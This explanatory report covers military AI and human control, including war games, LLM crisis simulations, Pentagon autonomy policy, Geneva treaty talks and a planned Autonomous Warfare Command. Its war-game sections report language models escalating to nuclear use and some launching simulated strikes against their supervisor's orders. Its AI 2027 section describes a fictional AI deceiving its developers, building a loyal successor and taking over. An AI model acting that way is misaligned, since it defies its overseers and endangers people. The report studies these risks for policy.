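*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are more careful with an autonomous weapon if they know it is unreliable. The study put 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president on a crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced a mass of small Chinese militia boats, and recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't. They also varied how well its crew was trained.

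Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. If the researchers split the teams evenly, each comparison had about 24 teams on either side, so they could have missed a moderate effect. But CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar result from randomised crisis games in 2023, in which changing the AI capabilities had no observable effect on players' strategy. People are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, but they will do this badly if they give the same instructions for a good machine and a bad one.

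In the second half of Lamparth's game, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese militiamen by mistake. The designers scripted this, so it isn't evidence that such weapons make such mistakes. But it fairly represents an adviser's position, because teams that had urged caution had to respond to the same deaths as the other teams.

### Language models as commanders

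Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models play the game by simulating whole teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched people on only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets. After a calm first move, 65% of human teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o.

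The simulated experts rarely disagreed. When the researchers told the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, or an "aggressive sociopath", the models' choices didn't change significantly, whereas a human team of either kind would presumably have behaved differently.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of imaginary countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.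 Better reasoning didn't prevent this. The study is the nearest thing to a real version of Hamilton's story, though the models were producing text and had no weapons.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested models in much longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model announced its next move but could then make a different one. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

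At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines made a huge difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with one, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak rose from nuclear posturing to threats of an all-out strike. An army that had tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it was safe. (Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the change.)

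GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. Payne lists it as reaching that outcome in 14% of its games because it twice picked a lesser nuclear option and the accident rule turned both choices into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

No people played Payne's game, so we can't tell whether they would have shown more restraint under the same rules. Every game had a winner, the rules gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and some briefings told the model that its opportunity might not come again. However, Lamparth and colleagues note that nuclear use also increased when the American military first tried replacing human players with computer models. Payne suggests that machines may lack the fear that held Kennedy and Khrushchev back in 1962, but he also considers the possibility that people have never faced enough pressure to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

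Models appear much less aggressive when they answer one question at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many versions of 151 invented nuclear problems and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

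That seems a long way from Payne's 95%, but Payne was counting whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%

A small risk in each answer can explain much of the difference. The rest probably comes from deadlines, opponents who retaliate, and rules that reward winning.

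Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked the same question five times with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis problems. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often if they have to reason in Japanese. An officer who asks once, in English, sees one confident recommendation and doesn't know that asking again might have produced a different one. Since people often follow an AI's advice even when it is random, the officer's approval might add very little human control.

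### Fifty people against a robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND ran in 2025 with a total of 50 players, including analysts and 17 current or former government officials. The players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers and were asked how they would respond to an attack on the United States involving robots. In the scenario, an unknown attacker has hacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people in Los Angeles have died. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents nobody controls carried out the attack and have started taking over factories.

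At first the players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a fight around Taiwan if China was responsible, but to get China's help locking down the world's networks if a rogue AI was. They couldn't do both, and they had no quick way to find out which was responsible.

All four groups of players wanted to shut down the dangerous machines and leave the others running, but they doubted that the government could do it. Manufacturers would have to help, and many of them might be abroad. A shutdown command might also fail on a hacked robot, so some players suggested building in physical switches. Two groups discussed security and civil rights, with good reason, because a government that can switch off any robot could use that power against its opponents. Two groups argued about whether to encourage citizens to destroy the machines.

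The researchers chose to make the AI go rogue, so the game can't show whether that will happen. The doubts about shutting robots down are better evidence because they came from the players, several of whom had helped run the agencies that would have to do it.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI takes over more and more of the company's research during 2027. Staff find evidence that the latest model, Agent-4, is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has an ending for each choice.

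In one ending the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials come to rely on the successor's advice. They give it factories and weapons because they think China is doing the same with its AI. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace that suits them both. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons and send drones after the survivors.

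In the other ending, the committee stops, builds safer AI, and still wins the race. Only a few people control the machines, and the scenario discusses how someone in that position could use the AI to seize power. In China, the government's own AI sabotages its attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup, carried out with the help of drones, leads to elections. Even this happy ending includes a robotic coup, which turns out well because the scenario assumes that the machines would side with the protesters.

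Some details have already turned out differently. In the story, the Pentagon is only starting to work directly with OpenBrain in late 2026, and bureaucracy slows it down. But American officers already relied on Anthropic's models by February 2026, when the government cut the company off. The authors expected the armed forces to depend on such a company later than they did, and didn't foresee this quarrel. The story also has one American company well ahead of its domestic rivals and China's top researchers working in a single national project by now. Instead, several American companies are close together at the front, and China's leading AI companies still compete with each other.

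None of this refutes the scenario, because nobody should expect a detailed story to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the full story has about an 11% chance of happening as written (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Extra detail makes a story less likely to happen, even as it makes the story more convincing and gives readers something to check. Fujimoto and Benz call *AI 2027* an influential policy analysis that favours clarity over precise analogy. It is reasonable to use it that way as long as nobody quotes its dates as findings.

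### Which failures recur

It helps to separate what the players did from what the designers had already decided:

| Exercise | How control failed | What the designers built in |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2020 game | Machines escalated too fast for the players, who also used autonomy as a signal | AI and autonomous systems on every side |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Experts' advice didn't depend on how well the weapon worked | The president's use of the weapon and the misfire |
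| Payne | Models escalated under deadlines and never made concessions | Deadlines, accidents and a winner |
| Smith and colleagues | Players doubted they could shut down selected robots | A rogue AI that had already spread worldwide |
| *AI 2027* | Officials rushed to deploy AI they couldn't check, or a few people controlled it | Everything |

Lack of time is the most common problem, appearing in some form in almost every exercise. The designers often created the time pressure themselves, but real operators have run out of time in the same way. Misplaced reliance on machines is nearly as common. Lamparth's experts were observed ignoring information about the weapon's quality, and in the imagined future of *AI 2027*, officials trust an adviser that is deceiving them.

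Rushed deployment is mostly an assumption in these games and scenarios. The games' designers generally gave both sides autonomous weapons at the start, so the players never had to decide whether to buy them. Only *AI 2027* depicts the rush itself, and it is based partly on about 25 table-top exercises run by its own team, so the scenario and the exercises shouldn't count as separate evidence. The academic work also overlaps, since Jacquelyn Schneider helped design the South China Sea exercise and co-wrote both of the 2024 papers on language models.

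Obedience to one person appears only in written scenarios, namely the second ending of *AI 2027* and the illustrative coups by Davidson and his co-authors. In the war games, the players act for governments whose right to give orders nobody disputes. No one plays a judge, a member of parliament or a general ordered to clear a square. Researchers could run a game with these roles fairly cheaply, giving half of the presidents soldiers and the other half robots. The rules would make the robots obey, so the interesting result would be whether the presidents with robots gave orders that the presidents with soldiers did not dare to give.

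## Do current rules require a human to decide on the use of force?

Law and written policy are supposed to determine how much a military's machines may do by themselves. No treaty requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, and neither does the Pentagon's published policy, which is one of the most detailed in the world. Governments argued throughout 2026 about whether to tighten or loosen these rules, but much less about who should be able to overrule the person in charge of the weapons.

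### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version is from 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

It is unclear what counts as "appropriate" human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had copied the phrase from the 2012 version of its directive without clearing up the ambiguity. Some vagueness is useful, because people can exercise judgment at different times. An officer who limits a drone's area, time and type of target before launch has used her judgment, although she never approves a particular attack.

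The procedure depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which can be a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. If the operator instead tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain type, the weapon is autonomous. By this definition, the three drones in Auterion's Florida test were semi-autonomous, while Sweden's ALMA was autonomous.

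Both kinds of weapon have to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator for more input. Operators need clear information about what the weapons are doing and a clear way to switch them off. Testers have to look for unexpected group behaviour, which should include cases like the swarm that sends a second drone when the operator switches off the first. The stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level rather than to eliminate them.

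Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide each time. They check the human controls, the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and the lawyers' review. But there are large exemptions:

| Weapon | Who selects the target? | Senior approval needed? |
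|---|---|---|
| Drones that strike only what an operator has selected | Operator | No |
| A crewed ship's automatic gun, which shoots down missiles while an operator can stop it | Machine | No |
| A new drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them | Machine | Yes, twice |
| The same drone when the military need is urgent | Machine | The deputy secretary can waive it |

Even under the strictest of these procedures, officials can approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition study described earlier, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version. He called that version "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

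Outsiders can't tell how demanding the senior review is or how many weapons the reviewers have approved or rejected. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. A legislative provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would at least require the defence secretary to give notice of waivers.

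A small survey suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its broader guidance on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were each developing an AI weapon or tool. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the department's six principles for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

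Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the thin staffing is harder to excuse. The directive also relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, and the 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

### Humans who monitor

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces choose what to attack. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. According to a new chapter on the future, a human initiates each action in current systems (a human in the loop), but the military will move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). The chapter also says that faster wars and rivals'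 progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and that the armed forces must avoid relying too much on AI output that no person has checked. It says AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes the future. The assurance of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions. If the decision to begin an operation counts as critical and each of the 500 strikes that follow counts as routine, a single human approval would satisfy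 it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, came closer to the directive's language in November when he said there had to be "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He also said that American forces still find targets mainly through intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work.

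He declined to discuss an American strike that hit a girls' school in Iran in February and killed more than 100 people. The planners had used an AI targeting system, and the government hasn't released the findings of its investigation. Until it does, outsiders can't know whether the AI contributed to the mistake or what the people reviewing the target checked.

### The revision due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had previously gone more than ten years between versions and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, had never had a fixed revision cycle.

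The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Tan was still discussing what the update should contain, and by early December no new directive had appeared publicly. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. People outside the government therefore cannot tell whether the 2023 text is still in force or what may have changed.

In the memorandum, the White House called for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to using it, but also for reliable and controllable systems. The new directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

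That definition doesn't settle who decides whether the president's objective is lawful, a problem that also arises with robots programmed to obey both the law and the head of state. The president is at the top of the chain of command, and the memorandum names nobody outside the executive branch to make that decision. It also gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

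The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or alter an AI system on which the forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make it harder for the head of an AI company to interfere with the army's machines, but it would also prevent a company from switching off its system if a president turned the machines on his opponents. The memorandum followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

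A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to warn against a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked six questions, about friendly fire, enemies who might provoke accidents, harm to civilians in host countries, and what the Pentagon had told its allies. The questions are sensible, but they all concern weapons that hit the wrong target or upset an ally. He did not ask about a president who deliberately uses the weapons against people at home.

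Congress may put some of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would make the review process a legal requirement. According to Liang, the text would require weapons to let operators intervene and to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also bar AI from any part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress. The Senate text would still leave the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" at the centre of the rules.

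### Two more years in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The talks have gone on for more than a decade, but members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2021 most members wanted to start negotiating a new treaty, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to block negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

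In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules should be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). In October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions put political pressure on governments but don't bind them.

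The convention's review conference, held every five years, then met in Geneva and ended on 21 November 2026. Its chairman had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts will write it and recommend what legal force it should have, according to A News. They must work by consensus, so the countries that blocked the binding mandate can also block a binding text.

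*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had supported talks on a binding agreement. That is far fewer than 163, probably because a country can vote for "an instrument" without wanting one that binds it. Reports differ on whether France and Germany wanted a strict timetable for binding rules or preferred a non-binding deal.

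Seven states formally proposed the negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They want to prevent machines from killing people without human control or anyone being accountable, and they think time is short. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador said, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. A soldier who fires a rifle knows roughly where the bullet will go, but one who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the organisation also doubts that such weapons could recognise them. It also objects to letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies, even if the weapons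 become very accurate.

The United States opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In a paper of 4 November it proposed five more years of expert work leading to a non-binding document, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Its diplomats had argued at the 2021 conference that a non-binding text would help to clarify what existing law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. The United States is one of the leading developers of these weapons and wants few limits on them. But diplomats who were present told The Guardian that the Americans were looking for a compromise, whereas Russia was deliberately using up time with procedural objections.

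Russia traditionally doesn't want to accept limits in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Israel also opposed binding rules in 2026. At earlier meetings it argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons might help armies obey it. Arkin similarly argues that robots don't panic or take revenge.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it warned that fully autonomous weapons would make wars cheaper and easier to start, and by 2021 it supported a ban on using them, but not on developing them. But it defines these weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper, China listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. A drone with a working off switch might escape the ban, even if its operator never used the switch.

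Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as other governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A majority could then move quickly. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Such a treaty could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

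### What Washington and Beijing said

While the Geneva conference was meeting, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI separately in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on AI's decision alone, and that a human must always take part. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares his account with that of China's foreign ministry. The ministry wrote that both countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but didn't mention limits on military systems.

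Neither government has published rules or a way to check whether the other complies. Bessent also didn't explain what taking part means. It could mean that a general approves an operation, or that an officer approves every strike in it. Under the first meaning, both countries could launch fully autonomous swarms without breaking the agreement, as long as a person ordered the launch. Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was easier to understand because it covered one type of weapon and one rare decision.

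The American government praised human control in Shenzhen while its diplomats in Geneva opposed a treaty that might require it. The two positions are compatible if the government wants to keep humans involved by choice and stay free to change the policy later.

### A ruler who follows the weapons rules

Suppose these rules applied to the president who kills strike organisers with drones. Because he selects every target himself, the Pentagon's directive would class his drones as semi-autonomous and would not require a senior review. It would require one only if he let the drones choose the targets. An American president appoints all the reviewers, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. He would also satisfy the agreement that Bessent described, because a human decides on every operation.

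The killings would be murder in almost any legal system and would violate the right to life under international human rights law. The directive also requires people who use these weapons to follow the law. But stopping him would take a prosecutor, a court or an officer able to act against him, and the rules on autonomous weapons don't create one.

He could also seize power while breaking fewer laws. For example, he could surround parliament with armed robots that have passed every test, and assign each group a trained operator who can switch them off. If the deputies then went home out of fear, without anyone firing a shot, the operation would have had all the human control that the weapons rules require, but the operators would have been under his command.

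A stricter rule might seem to help by forcing him to involve more people, each of whom could refuse. The number turns out to be small. The 77,000 strikes that Ukraine counted in October 2025 come to about 2,500 a day. If a person had to spend a full minute checking each one:

2,500 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 42 hours of checking a day

Six people working eight-hour shifts could do that. At ten minutes a strike, about 52 people could. In the garrison example, robots replaced 17,000 soldiers and police, so a rule requiring careful human approval would bring back less than 1% of them. The ruler could also choose those few dozen people for their loyalty. (Real strikes come in bursts, so he would need more people than this, but nowhere near thousands.)

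Much of what a ruler does with robots falls outside the weapons rules. The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, such as drones that follow people or vehicles that supply his forces. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the 2023 version doesn't bind the CIA, and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

American agencies have some rules on using AI domestically. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the border and immigration forces, bars its staff from relying on AI output alone to arrest or search people. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that in September 2026 the department gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including bans on particular uses, as long as the exception is consistent with the law and with government-wide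 policy. The officer must document the reasons and consult other officials, all of whom work for the department.

The Geneva convention has a similar gap. It governs international wars and, since an amendment agreed in 2001, civil wars, but it excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore apply to a drone used against rebels in a civil war, but not to the same drone used against a crowd in the capital, unless it were written to cover both. The laws of war can even be stricter than those on policing. For example, countries have agreed not to use tear gas as a method of warfare, but their police may use it on their own citizens.

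A weapons treaty could still make a takeover less likely if it took effect early enough. The ban that the Red Cross proposes would keep armies from buying machines that target people on their own, so a future ruler wouldn't inherit any. He could order some after taking power, but he would still depend on soldiers while the machines were being designed and built. A court could later use the records described in the Senate text to determine who had selected each target. That might make a ruler hesitate if he expects to lose power one day, but it would give a ruler who expects to keep power a reason to control the court.

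## Who can check a government that commands autonomous forces?

Rules on autonomous weapons would not stop a president who picks the targets himself. Other people would have to stop him, such as legislators, judges, military officers or the companies that supply his machines.

South Korea's legislators showed how fast a legislature can check a president. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed over fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, with soldiers already inside the building, all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to lift it. One of the soldiers' commanders later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, but the soldiers never did, and before dawn Yoon agreed to lift martial law. The members were able to vote in time because the soldiers were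 slow, and drones that kept everyone away from the fence would have prevented the vote.

The fullest evidence on the other checks comes from the United States. The Pentagon's planning for a command for autonomous forces is largely public, and since 2025 states, judges, officers and a supplier have all clashed with the president over the use of military power.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

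Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It would be a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. The United States has 11 of these, some for regions such as the Middle East and others for functions such as special operations. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt quickly, and that he would "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

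A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders, Owen West (a former marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader) and Max Strasiser (a senior enlisted Navy SEAL), report directly to Hegseth, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A four-star general or admiral would run the command and answer to the defence secretary, who answers to the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, would advise but not give orders.

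Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment and manage a budget much as the army or navy does. West and Strasiser say competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in bulk, according to MeriTalk. For now the services keep most of the money and purchasing, but the project's office already recommends how they should spend it, according to National Law Review. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own branch of the command.

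The command has no settled budget yet. The best guide is the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's existing organisation for this work. Its funding would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to more than $54 billion in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. That is more than the request for the whole Marine Corps. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that internal documents show the Pentagon intended to turn the group into a combatant command.

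Sources disagree about whether the president needs Congress to create the command. Vincent writes that it requires a new law. National Law Review says the president can create it under an existing one, as Donald Trump did when he revived Space Command in 2019, and must then notify Congress within 60 days. The second reading looks right, because the existing law gives the president the power to establish such commands. Other steps are harder to take alone:

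| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Create the command | President, who then notifies Congress |
| Appoint a four-star commander | President, with the Senate's consent |
| Hand over powers the defence secretary already has | Defence secretary |
| Grant special budget and buying powers | Probably Congress |
| Pay for tens of billions of dollars' worth of drones | Congress |

West and Strasiser have planned for a refusal by Congress. In their memo of 30 November, they note that if it passes no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Commanders below the secretary can also act on their own. In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, who had earlier led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, set up a separate autonomous warfare command for Latin America by his own directive, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare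 Command* (2026).

### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar in June, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command that the president could choose not to create. The text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would give the command its own budget line and require yearly reports to Congress. It would cap contracts for experimental and early equipment at $20 million each, but the commander could buy without that cap from catalogues in which the services had already agreed prices.

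The committee also barred the robot commander from controlling operations in another command's area unless that area's commander handed over control or the defence secretary specifically ordered it. Northern Command is responsible for the United States itself, so the robot commander could not send machines into Chicago on his own initiative. The limit would protect each commander's authority over his own area, but it would not restrain the president or the defence secretary, who could send the machines with one order.

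Another part of the text looks like a mistake for oversight. Except for programmes on the list of the Pentagon's independent testing office, the commander would be the main authority on whether the robots had passed their operational tests, so the person who most wanted the robots would be judging many of them.

In early December, congressional leaders were still negotiating the final defence bill, and the bill's support for a new command looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

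### Would one command be better?

Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee, argues that a single command would standardise how the services use unmanned systems and make sure they all adopt the latest ones. His argument has some merit. Four services that buy drones separately can pay four times for the same research and end up with incompatible radios. A dedicated command could also give robot specialists a career, so that the army could promote good drone operators and keep them working with drones.

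Hegseth himself wants fewer four-star generals, and critics doubt that the command would save money. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities told reporters that it would duplicate work done elsewhere, and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute expects it to become "a sales team for robotics", according to Common Dreams.

Other critics object to the centralisation. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argues that engineers should design drones together with the crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles they will fight beside. It quotes David Deptula, a retired general, warning that a separate command would open a "seam" between the robots and the commanders responsible for winning the battle. Both have interests at stake, since the association advocates for the air force, which could lose control of some drones, and weapons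 companies help fund Deptula's institute.

West and Strasiser have partly answered this by promising to let regional commanders choose their own mix of machines. If they keep that promise, authority within the command would be more shared than concentrated in one general.

These critics worry about losing battles rather than about coups. The command's effect on political oversight is mixed. The president already has legal authority over every American military robot, and a new headquarters wouldn't give him more. Congress might even find the robots easier to watch with one budget line and one general to question than with dozens of programmes spread across four services. The greater danger is in the standards the command would set. If every service's robots ran the same software and took updates from the same office, a few people there could change how all of them behave.

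### What Congress can stop

Congress has more power over a president when he needs it to act than when he only needs it to do nothing, and he needs it to act to fund drones. The Pentagon asked for close to $74 billion for drones and defences against them in 2027, and nearly all of the autonomous warfare group's share depended on a special budget bill, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Funding problems could also hold back the new command, according to Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026).

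The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the special budget bill, worth $350 billion to the military, "is not going to happen" (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). Congress may therefore have stopped most of a 240-fold increase without voting against it, although the White House says it will look for the money elsewhere. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Defense Daily, *Defense Watch*), so they will probably decide whether to confirm the first commander.

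This kind of check is slow, which matters little while the robots are still on order, but it weakens once they arrive. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, because the framers feared that a ruler could turn a permanent army against the public. Soldiers need pay every month, and an unpaid army soon becomes a problem for its commander. A robot the government has already bought needs only electricity and repairs. In the earlier garrison example, the ruler would need wages for 3,000 people instead of 20,000, which he might manage for a while without Congress.

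To stop a deployment that has already begun, Congress would normally have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can uphold it. Removing a president also takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the House of Representatives impeached Trump within a week, but the Senate took another month to vote and fell ten votes short of convicting him.

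Legislators could write tighter limits in advance. Besides the review rules described in the last section, the Senate committee's text would create a database of failures and near misses by autonomous systems. But according to Liang, its protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those some Democratic senators had proposed.

### Troops in American cities

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the constitution or Congress has authorised it. Offenders face up to two years in prison, but the charges would have to come from federal prosecutors, who work for the president and have never won a conviction under the act. The act doesn't normally cover the National Guard, each state's part-time troops, while a governor commands them.

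The largest exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help, or against a state's wishes if he considers that unrest has made it impracticable to enforce federal law by ordinary means. He must first order the crowd to disperse, but he doesn't need approval from Congress or a judge, and the Act sets no time limit. The Supreme Court held in 1827, in a case about an earlier version of this power, that the president alone decides whether the emergency exists.

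Presidents have sometimes used this power to protect people's rights. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to escort nine black students into a school after the governor had used the Guard to keep them out. A law that let governors or local courts veto such a deployment would have allowed the governor to keep excluding those students.

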